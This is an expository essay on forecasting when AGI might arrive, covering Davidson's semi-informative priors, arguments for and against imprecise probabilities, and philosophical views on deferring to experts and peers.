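- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how strongly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, or a given increase in research or computing power.

The forecaster imagines that she has already seen v successes in v/f trials, so her initial success rate is f. If n real trials then fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is

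v/(v/f + n).

Setting f = 1/2 and v = 1 gives 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. For any f, if v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020 and looked 16 years ahead, to the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, and setting f = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4%.

| First-trial probability | Hazard rate after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Median wait from 2020 |
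|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 65 years |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 163 years |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 363 years |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1,063 years |

With f = 1/2, the 64 failures cut the hazard rate by a factor of 33. With f = 1/300, they cut it by only 18%, because 64 years of failure would not surprise someone who expected the work to take centuries. A very low forecast for 2036 therefore has to come mainly from thinking in 1956 that AGI would be very hard, rather than from the failures since then.

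The choice of v matters less. With f = 1/300, increasing v from 0.5 to 10 only raises the forecast for 2036 from 3.6% to 5.1%. If f is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the hazard rate falls to 1/1100 when v is 0.1, 1/200 when v is 1, and 1/110 when v is 10. In the limit of infinite v, the rate stays at f however many trials fail. Davidson thought the drop was too large at v = 0.1 and too small at v = 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

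The start date matters little if it is recent. With f = 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8% instead of 4.2%. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This made the seven millennia before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years and gave a forecast of about 3%. Counting from 50,000 years ago also gives early years too much weight, since very little of that time went into anything resembling AI research.

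### The reference class problem

The forecast depends most on f, which Davidson estimated from reference classes, meaning sets of past cases similar to AGI. The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many such classes, which can have very different success rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed Davidson's report, has argued that some version of this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

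Davidson used four classes and considered the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the failures, he conservatively gave AGI only a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to f = 1/300. His optimistic estimate was f = 1/50.

He also looked at developments that had transformed work and society. Assuming there had been two, he concluded that f should be below 1/130. His third class was technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. He thought about ten of these would be transformative if built but expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade, so he set an upper limit of about 1/100. His fourth class was notable mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which were solved each year. This class had the best data,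 but he considered it the least relevant. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who gave these much weight would choose a far lower f. Davidson said that all his arguments from reference classes were fairly weak, and that someone could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Dividing 1/300 by three lowers the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 1.6%, and multiplying it by three raises the forecast to 8.9%. The method makes it easier to see where two forecasters disagree, but they can't use it to decide which class to use.

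### Counting researchers and computing power

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a calendar year is an odd unit of effort. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He used percentages because he did not even know the order of magnitude of the work required.

He justified this with a standard model of research, in which L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ and φ are constants:

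dA/dt = δLA^φ.

If φ is less than 1, A is proportional to a power of the total researcher-years so far, so each 1% increase in researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. If equal percentage improvements in technology are equally likely to produce AGI, each 1% increase in researcher-years is a trial with the same chance of success.

He set the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would stay the same if AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. But he estimated that AI research was growing at about 11%, which produces roughly two and a half times as many trials each year. That is equivalent to 159 ordinary years of failed trials before 2020 and another 40 years of trials by 2036. With f = 1/300, the chance of success is then 40/498, or 8%. The extra past failures lower the forecast, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

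For computing power, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system. Davidson expected many such trials by 2036 because he assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold and that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. If he set f by comparing the value of computing power with that of research, the forecast was about 10%.

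His central figure for computing power was higher, at 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to methods in which failures count only from a much later point, when developers first used enough computation to run a human brain for two weeks. The largest system in 2020 had used only about 300 times that amount, so few failures counted against AGI.

### Weighting the rules

Davidson combined these rules by giving each an initial weight, then adjusting the weights according to how well each had predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2020. He illustrated the adjustment with an imaginary button that pops on 80% of presses if a hidden coin landed heads, and on 1% if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. Likewise, a rule that had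 assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 should lose weight.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the clock | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
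| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He chose the initial weights by intuition. He considered the low and high columns fairly extreme because each combines several cautious or several aggressive assumptions.

Assigning some probability to AGI being impossible limits how much a higher f can raise the forecast. If the forecaster uses only a calendar-year rule, raising f from 1/100 to 1/10 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 18%. But if she starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, the same change lowers the chance slightly, from 6.3% to 5.9%. With f at 1/10, she expected AGI to be easy, so 64 years of failure are strong evidence that it can't be done and raise her probability that it is impossible from 20% to 67%.

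### Does research consist of trials?

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 summary from the research group Epoch AI, argued that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. The commenter called the resulting prior "useless".

A forecaster using Davidson's framework can avoid this problem by describing f in terms of longer periods. With v = 1, choosing f = 1/300 is the same as giving AGI a 25% chance in the first century of work and a 50% chance in the first 299 years. She can have an opinion about these periods without imagining a first attempt. She could also ignore trials and treat the formula as a distribution over the total time required. This makes f meaningful, but she still has to justify the 25%.

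Another objection is that research builds on earlier research. A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* pointed out that the rule treats years as independent, even though improving technology should make success more likely over time. AGI was surely less likely to appear in 1957 than in 1970, but Davidson's basic model gives 1957 the higher probability.

In response, he tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25% and assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. With two achievements, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rose to 6.9%. Requiring several achievements makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls later in the century. He also tried models in which the steps must come in order. After about 50 years, their hazard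 rates were within a factor of two of the basic model's.

This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. Suppose she knows that three independent achievements are still missing and applies Laplace's rule to each. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is 20% cubed, or 0.8%, instead of 20%. Davidson's simple model therefore works well for someone who doesn't know how far the research has got, but most people forecasting AGI know at least something about that.

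### What has changed since 2021

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, how quickly they were improving and what experts expected. He thought the abilities of AI systems in 2021 should lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI was still far from running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. But expert surveys pointed to higher probabilities over the following decades. He offered the 8% as a starting point for people who would then consider this evidence.

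Since then, more years have passed without AGI. When Davidson added the assumption that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year rule with f = 1/300 gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2% in 2020, and a median date of 2395.

AI systems have since begun to do original scientific research, an ability that Davidson listed as missing. Forecasters who take such progress into account, including the LEAP panel and Lifland and colleagues, give dates centuries earlier.

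A rule that counts only failed years can't take this kind of evidence into account. Its hazard rate falls every year until the technology arrives, even if each year brings the technology visibly closer. Davidson recognised that his framework is less useful when people can measure both their progress so far and its rate, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

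## The case for holding a set of distributions instead of one

Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, depending on assumptions for which he had only weak arguments. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a forecaster in this position should keep every distribution that her evidence leaves open, and treat the whole set as her state of belief, instead of picking one. This approach is called imprecise probability, a term that dates back at least to a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley.

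### What a set says about a date

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of distributions to a committee. Each member has a complete probability distribution and updates it on new evidence in the usual way. The committee's probability for an event is the range from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster assumes a technology's arrival has a constant hazard rate, but can say only that the chance it arrives by the end of 2036 is between 5% and 60%. Her set then contains every constant-rate distribution that fits this range.

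| | Slowest member | Fastest member |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2036 | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of arrival by 2046 | 10% | 84% |
| Median wait | 135 years | 7.6 years |

A forecaster who holds a set of distributions would graph it as two cumulative curves with a gap between them. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) calls such a pair of bounds a p-box. The gap is different from the spread of a single distribution. Ord's distribution for AGI is very wide, but it still gives one exact probability for arrival by 2036.

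### Joyce's argument from the weight of evidence

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. A forecaster who uses single numbers gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and to a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, although for the untossed coin she has only a lack of reasons to favour either side. Joyce would give 50% for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the other. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), which argues against this view, quotes Joyce calling imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On Joyce's view, more computing power wouldn't justify an exact number, because the evidence doesn't support one.

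Defenders of single distributions reply that a single distribution can also represent the weight of evidence, through how far its probabilities move when new evidence arrives. Under Laplace's rule, one head moves the probability of heads from 50% to 67% for the untossed coin, but only from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin. This seems right, but it can't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin.

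Daniel Ellsberg made the preference for known odds famous in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second that blue is more likely than red, so no single distribution fits both. A set of distributions that gives blue any probability from 0 to 2/3 does fit both, if the person prefers known odds. Critics answer that people may suspect the bet is rigged. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than its reputation suggests, and even a common preference may not be rational.

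A set also avoids the paradoxes of indifference, since the set of all distributions over a waiting time is the same whether she describes the wait in years or in speeds. As DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *Should you go with your best guess?*, the paradoxes return if she averages her set into one distribution. In the example above, the probability for 2036 is 32.5% if she takes the midpoint of the probabilities, 38% if she takes the midpoint of the hazard rates, and 9% if she takes the midpoint of the median waits.

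DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of the range are also arbitrary, with no clear reason to choose 5% to 60% over 4% to 65%. DiGiovanni answers that beliefs are vague, and that a set with arbitrary edges is still less arbitrary than a single number. That is reasonable, but it weakens Joyce's argument, because a forecaster who says 30% can also say that she means it roughly.

### Sets that learn too little

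The forecaster in the example would learn nothing from ten more years without the technology. Each distribution in her set has a fixed hazard rate, so the chance of arrival in the following decade would still be 5% to 60%. If she had instead divided her belief equally between the slowest and fastest distributions, her estimate would have started at 32.5% and fallen to 21%, because a decade without the technology is evidence for the slower rate.

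Philosophers call this belief inertia. It affects any set in which the probability of a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 100%, and Rinard uses it to argue against such sets in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. Walley accepted that a forecaster who starts in complete ignorance can't learn, but thought that one who starts with a slightly narrower set could. Suppose the forecaster's set contains every way of dividing her belief between the slow and fast rates that gives each at least 10%. Her range for the next decade starts at 10.5% to 54.5%, then becomes 7.5% to 48.5% after one failed decade and 5% to 11% after five. But she then has to defend the 10%, which is the kind of prior judgement she had hoped to avoid.

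### White's coin

In 2010, Roger White published a case in which learning something widens the range. White takes a claim X about which you know nothing. He writes X on one side of a fair coin and not-X on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with X showing.

Before the toss, your probability for heads was 50%. Now that X is showing, heads is up only if X is true. If x is your probability for X, the chance of getting heads and seeing X was x/2, and the chance of seeing X at all was x/2 + (1 − x)/2, or one half. Dividing the first by the second gives x as your new probability for heads. If x ranges from 0 to 100%, so does your probability for heads, and the same happens if not-X is showing. This widening is called dilation.

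White objects that you knew in advance that your probability would spread to 0 to 100%. The Reflection principle requires your belief today to match what you expect to believe tomorrow, so you should already have said 0 to 100%, even though you know the coin is fair.

The usual reply is that every member of the committee obeys Reflection. A member who gives X 90% moves to 90% for heads if X shows and to 10% if not-X shows, and these two probabilities average 50%. Members who disagree about X ought to disagree about what the toss means, just as people would. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's version of this reply is inadequate and that defenders of sets must either reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other responses, changing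 the rule for updating and excluding the sets that dilate.

The committee reply explains why the range widens, but the widening still causes a practical problem. Suppose x runs from 5% to 60%, and you own a ticket that pays $1 for heads. If you value the ticket by its lowest expected payoff, it is worth 50 cents before the toss. Afterwards it is worth 5 cents if X shows and 40 cents if not-X shows. You would then sell it for 41 cents whichever you saw, so you would pay not to look. With a single distribution, free information never has a negative expected value.

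### Choosing with a set

Under the rule of maximin expected utility, an agent values each act by its lowest expected payoff across the set and chooses the act with the highest such value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds learning programs on a related rule. DiGiovanni prefers maximality, a more permissive rule that excludes an act only if some alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

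Planners must design flood defences before they know how often future floods will come, as the philosopher Seamus Bradley notes, and they have developed a more practical method for such problems. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation call their version robust decision making. It starts with candidate plans instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and record its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails badly and revise it to cope with them. They leave probability until last, when they ask how likely those conditions would have to be for a different plan to be better.

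Suppose a company is deciding how much to prepare for a new technology, and it puts the probability that the technology arrives by 2036 at between 5% and 60%. Dollar figures are in millions.

| | If it arrives | If it doesn't | Expected at 5% | Expected at 15% | Expected at 60% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −5 | −15 | −60 | 70 |
| Partial programme | −50 | −10 | −12 | −16 | −34 | 20 |
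| Full programme | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 30 |

Doing nothing is best if the probability is below 16.7%, the full programme is best above 50%, and the partial programme is best in between. A forecaster whose single wide distribution gives 15% therefore does nothing. A forecaster who holds a set of distributions would choose the full programme under maximin, and the partial one by minimising the greatest regret, a much simplified form of Lempert's approach. Maximality permits all three options, because each is best at some probability in the set.

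If the range were 20% to 45%, the partial programme would be best under every distribution in the set, and all of these rules would lead to the same choice as any single distribution inside the range. So before arguing about sets, the company should check whether its range includes a probability at which its decision would change. It can also use the set to estimate how much research is worth. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends calculating this value for each distribution in the set. Here, knowing in advance whether the technology will arrive by 2036 would be worth between $3.5 million and $15 million.

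Maximin can be excessively cautious. If the full programme cost $33.9 million, the rule would still favour it over the partial one. Choosing the full programme would save $0.1 million if the chance of arrival is 60%, but waste $21.9 million if it is 5%.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for making choices with a set of distributions is acceptable. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose probability for a claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. She knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

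Suppose bet A wins $15 if a hypothesis is false and loses $10 if it is true, and bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone with a single probability for the hypothesis takes A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always takes at least one. If she instead holds a set of probabilities from 10% to 80%, A's expected payoff ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10. When she considers each bet separately, maximality allows her to reject it and maximin requires her to, so she may turn down both and forgo the $5 she would be certain to gain by taking both.

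Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, as her betting probability, but if it is odd for vague evidence to require a probability of exactly 45%, it is just as odd for it to require a price of exactly $45 for a $100 ticket. In later corrections, Elga accepts Sarah Moss's point that midpoint betting need not match any single distribution, which makes the rule look even worse. In the first example of this section, the midpoints for arrival before 2036, between 2036 and 2046, and later add up to 100.5%. The bettor could also resolve to take B if she refuses A. Elga replies that once she has refused A, B offers her exactly what it would have if A had never been offered, so her refusal gives her no reason to take B.

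Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, pointed out that one kind of decision rule for sets of distributions forbids turning down both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and defend rules that permit turning down both.

Maximin also avoids this problem if she looks ahead and counts her total winnings. Once she holds A, adding B raises her lowest expected payoff from −$5 to a certain $5, so she would take it. If she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and end up with nothing, so she takes both. Under maximality she can still end up with nothing, because she may refuse A while expecting to take B, and then find that B is optional. Elga's bets are therefore a bigger problem for maximality than for maximin, and the reverse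 is true of White's coin.

### Whether choices reveal a single distribution

A common objection is that people have to act, and that their actions show what probability they really hold. DiGiovanni quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares making a version of this argument, in which every decision is a kind of bet.

A single distribution can explain nearly any one choice, but it may not explain two choices made under maximin. If the company in the table buys the full programme, it looks as if it puts the chance of arrival above 50%. Suppose it can also buy a ticket that costs $200,000 and pays $1 million if the technology arrives by 2036, a bet too small to affect its choice of programme. Under maximin it refuses, because the ticket's lowest expected payoff is $50,000, less than its price. Refusing makes sense only for a probability below 20%, which contradicts the probability above 50% implied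 by buying the programme.

Under maximality, a small improvement can similarly test whether a company is indifferent or undecided. An indifferent company will choose whichever option has an extra $1 million added to it. But if the company is undecided between doing nothing and the full programme, adding $1 million to either will leave it undecided, because doing nothing is $25 million better at 5% and $30 million worse at 60%.

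Some theorems derive a single distribution from a person's preferences, but they assume that she can rank every pair of options, which defenders of sets deny. DiGiovanni adds that someone who can't rank two options by their consequences may choose between them on other grounds, such as a moral duty, without forming a more exact belief.

Lewis's more empirical argument for single numbers is that people who give precise forecasts on murky geopolitical questions do better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that stating a range isn't the same as guessing at random, and that success in geopolitics may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Both points are fair, but ranges are hard to test. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise forecasts. If the technology arrives by 2036, the log scores of the members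 in the 5% to 60% set run from −3.0 to −0.5, and any rule that combines these into one score may reward the forecaster for reporting a range she doesn't believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) works on scoring methods that take every member into account.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Some recent work argues for imprecision on the grounds that people haven't conceived of many of the things that could happen. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that this makes the expected value of any large-scale strategy a range too wide for strategies to be compared. *Cluelessness* sets out the conclusion that we aren't justified in preferring any action to another on these grounds.

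West (2026) is more optimistic in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. He treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, in which people know the relevant facts but haven't worked out what follows from them. He argues that they can estimate how much they are still missing. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson similarly observe that people can't choose what they are unaware of, but do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them.

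This problem affects a forecast of a date less than a decision based on that forecast. "The technology arrives by 2036" covers every route to the technology, including those nobody has imagined, so a forecaster can give it a probability without listing them. But the company that enters −50 for a partial programme assumes it knows what the technology's arrival would do to its business.

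## Arguments for and against deferring

A forecaster who can't defend a distribution of her own, or even a set of them, can adopt the distribution of someone who knows more. *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that everyone already defers on most questions. But philosophers disagree about what deferring involves and how far people should defer to those they disagree with.

### Treating someone as an expert

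The simplest case is complete deference. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes trusting a weather forecaster so fully that, given that her probability of rain is 60%, his own is 60% too. Borrowing a term from Haim Gaifman, he says that he treats her as an expert about the weather. In general, for any claim A within the expert's subject,

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x.

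Deferring to an expert on when a technology will arrive means adopting the expert's whole probability distribution over arrival dates, including its spread. Someone who hasn't yet heard the forecast can defer by averaging the forecasts the expert might give, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the expert is equally likely to give 20% or 60% to arrival by 2040, her own probability should be 40%. The Reflection principle, which White used to argue against sets of distributions, is the same rule with one's future self as the expert.

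Elga notes that this kind of trust has two parts. He defers to the forecaster's information, because she has all of his evidence and more. He also defers to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from her evidence. Either part can fail alone. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and misread it. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance, he shouldn't copy her figure, but he shouldn't ignore it either. He should believe what she would believe if he told her about the clouds. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If X is his extra information and P′ is her probability distribution, the rule is

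P(A | her distribution is P′) = P′(A | X).

A published forecast can't account for later news, so someone who defers in December to the LEAP panel's June forecast should ask what its members would say if they had seen the past six months' news. Suppose they gave an event a 20% chance in June, and would consider the news since then four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so she should say 50%. The factor of four has to be the panel's estimate, because if she uses her own, she is no longer deferring to their judgement.

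Lewis recommends much the same for people who think they have evidence that the experts lack, but warns that most of them are wrong about this. The experts may already know the evidence and consider it too weak to mention. He suggests publishing the evidence and seeing whether the experts change their minds.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because we can't be certain that we have picked a good one.

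### Experts who doubt themselves

The expert principle has a more technical problem when experts aren't sure that their own opinion is the one to follow. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest.

Suppose you want to follow whichever of two forecasters is better informed about whether a technology will arrive by 2040, but you don't know which one to follow. The optimist gives arrival a 90% chance and the pessimist gives it 20%. All three of you know that the optimist is better informed if the technology will arrive by then, and the pessimist is if it won't. The optimist is therefore only 90% sure of being better informed.

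Under the expert principle, if you learn that the better-informed forecaster's probability is 90%, yours should be 90% too. But you then also know that this forecaster is the optimist, and therefore that the technology will arrive, so your probability should be 100%. The same conflict arises with any expert who is less than certain of being the expert, so nobody could defer to such an expert.

Several philosophers have proposed a repair, similar to Elga's guru rule, in which you adopt the opinion the expert would have if she were told that she was the expert. In the example, the optimist would then be certain of arrival, and so would you. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose the better-informed forecaster gives arrival a 20% chance if the technology is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. This forecaster always leans the wrong way but still satisfies the rule, because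 anyone who learned which forecaster was better informed would know whether the technology was coming.

One proposal is that you defer to someone if you would rather let them make any decision for you than make it yourself. Suppose your own probability is 50%, and someone offers you a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the technology arrives by 2040. You would buy the ticket if you were deciding alone, but if you defer to a forecaster, you would rather let the forecaster decide whether you buy it.

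| Who decides | Their probability, if it will arrive / if it won't | Gain if it arrives | Gain if it doesn't | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 50% / 50% | 60 cents | −40 cents | 10 cents |
| The expert | 90% / 20% | 60 cents | 0 | 30 cents |
| The expert who leans the wrong way | 20% / 80% | 0 | −40 cents | −20 cents |

It makes sense to defer to the expert in the second row, who does at least as well as you on average at every ticket price, but not to the expert in the third row.

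Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

For example, if you learn that the expert expects a wait of at least 20 years, you should expect at least 20 years too. This condition holds if and only if you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

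The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which you give three possible outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and you trust the expert's probabilities in the required way, whatever they turn out to be. Every expert you might be dealing with would favor a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 on those outcomes, but you expect to lose 0.26 on it. A date has far more than three possible values, so trusting someone's probabilities for particular deadlines doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can safely let them choose a plan.

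You can trust someone in this way without copying their numbers. *Local Trust* describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%, but whom you should still allow to decide for you. Suppose she says 95%, 75% or 5% equally often, and the events happen 99%, 70% and 1% of the time respectively. If all you know is that such events happen 57% of the time, you will do better by letting her choose your bets. But if she tells you 75%, you should believe 70%. Someone can therefore rely on an expert's forecast of when a technology will arrive and still correct its spread for known overconfidence.

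### Disagreement between equals

Most advisers fall somewhere between hopeless and clearly better than you. Elga counts a friend as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. He thinks you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. This equal weight view is the strictest of the conciliatory views, which all hold that you should move towards a peer's opinion when you learn that they disagree with you.

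Elga argues for it with the example of a horse race. You watch the finish with a friend whom you consider as good a judge as yourself. You think horse A won, and she thinks horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. Then you would have some evidence that you are the better judge. Over 20 such disagreements, you would become 95% confident that you had been right in more than half of them, without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, and he seems right, because comparing your answers with hers can't show that yours are better.

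This argument also counts against the view that you may give your own opinion extra weight because it is yours, and against the view, which Elga attributes to Thomas Kelly, that whoever has read the evidence correctly may keep their opinion. Elga replies that even if you are the better judge, you can't learn this from the disagreements alone.

The equal weight view lets you take account of how a disagreement came about. Suppose you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you calculate that each share is $28 while she calculates $280. Beforehand, you would probably have said that if one of you got a wild answer, that person was more likely to be wrong, so you may favour your own figure. If she finds your answer equally wild, and such disputes have gone either way in the past, you should go back to thinking you are 50% likely to be right.

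Lewis's argument for strong modesty starts from the same symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice, the equal judges, put the probability that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing about trees and hears only their figures, should say 60%, which over thousands of trees would give a smaller error than favouring either judge. Lewis then argues that the judges should say 60% too. They have reasons that Oliver lacks, but their probabilities already reflect those reasons, so a judge who gives her own reasons further weight is counting them twice.

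He extends this from two people to many. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 people's estimates has a tenth of the typical individual's error. He also extends it from equals to superiors, comparing your brain to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock. In that case, he says, you should give your own view almost no weight instead of averaging the two.

Lewis admits that the averaging step is weaker than the symmetry behind it. He gives an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two coins have both landed heads and two people have each seen a different one. Each gives a 50% chance that both are heads. When they hear each other's figure, both should become certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Two people with separate evidence for the same conclusion should also end up more confident than either was alone. Averaging their estimates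 makes sense when they have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Lewis also mentions Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that ideal reasoners who start with the same prior and know each other's probabilities can't go on disagreeing. Under deep ignorance, two forecasters often disagree because their priors differ, so the theorem doesn't show that either has made a mistake.

### Who counts as an equal

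People with firm opinions on controversial subjects usually know clever, well-informed people who disagree. If they must weigh all these opinions equally, they will have to suspend judgement about nearly everything. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

Elga avoids it by denying that most of these people are peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still expects Beth to be wrong about it. If Ann also sets aside her views on the related questions, Elga thinks there is no longer any fact about how reliable she considers Beth. With a multiplication problem, however, Ann can judge how reliable Beth is at arithmetic without first solving the problem herself.

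Disagreements about AGI are often more like Ann and Beth's than like disputes over arithmetic. Someone whose median is 2030 may also disagree with someone whose median is 2050 about whether current methods are enough and how much AI will speed up its own development. On Elga's view, neither has to change their forecast much. He concedes that in practice his rule leads people to defer most to those who agree with them on related questions, though he thinks it still requires much more deference than most people show.

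Lewis thinks both forecasters should ask how an outsider would judge them. An outsider who saw two groups of similar ability would have no reason to favor either, and one more person joining a group after a few months of study would hardly change that. This argument is more convincing when the groups' abilities can be compared without first settling the dispute.

Elga's defence is also of little use to someone in deep ignorance. She has few opinions on the related questions, so she has little reason to discount people who answer them differently.

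### Whether modesty rejects itself

Few people accept strong modesty. Lewis himself reports that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, support conciliatory views. Someone who defers to experts on every question should presumably also defer to epistemologists on whether to defer, and so reject strong modesty.

If you hold that people should give ground in every dispute, and most of your peers reject that view, then by your own view you should both follow it and give it up. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this problem refutes any such view. He argues that a partly conciliatory view avoids it, because on that view we should give ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement.

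Lewis makes the same exception and admits that it is inelegant. He adds that other theories run into similar trouble when applied to themselves. He also suggests that some of his opponents may be defending a right to keep one's own view, without claiming that doing so is more accurate.

The exception makes little difference to forecasters, since the date of AGI isn't a question about disagreement. But it means Lewis trusts his own reasoning over that of most specialists on at least one subject, so he needs to explain why other subjects can't be exceptions too.

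### Choosing experts without being one

We can't defer until we decide who the experts are, and that seems to require judging their arguments. Lewis agrees that nobody can start from an outside view alone, but he thinks we need only a few initial beliefs about who is reliable on what, which we can revise later.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could justifiably choose between two people who claim expertise but contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

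A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but when two experts debate, she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as a fair, though inconclusive, sign that the first expert knows more. Speed and polish are worse signs, because people can learn to answer quickly and smoothly without learning the subject.

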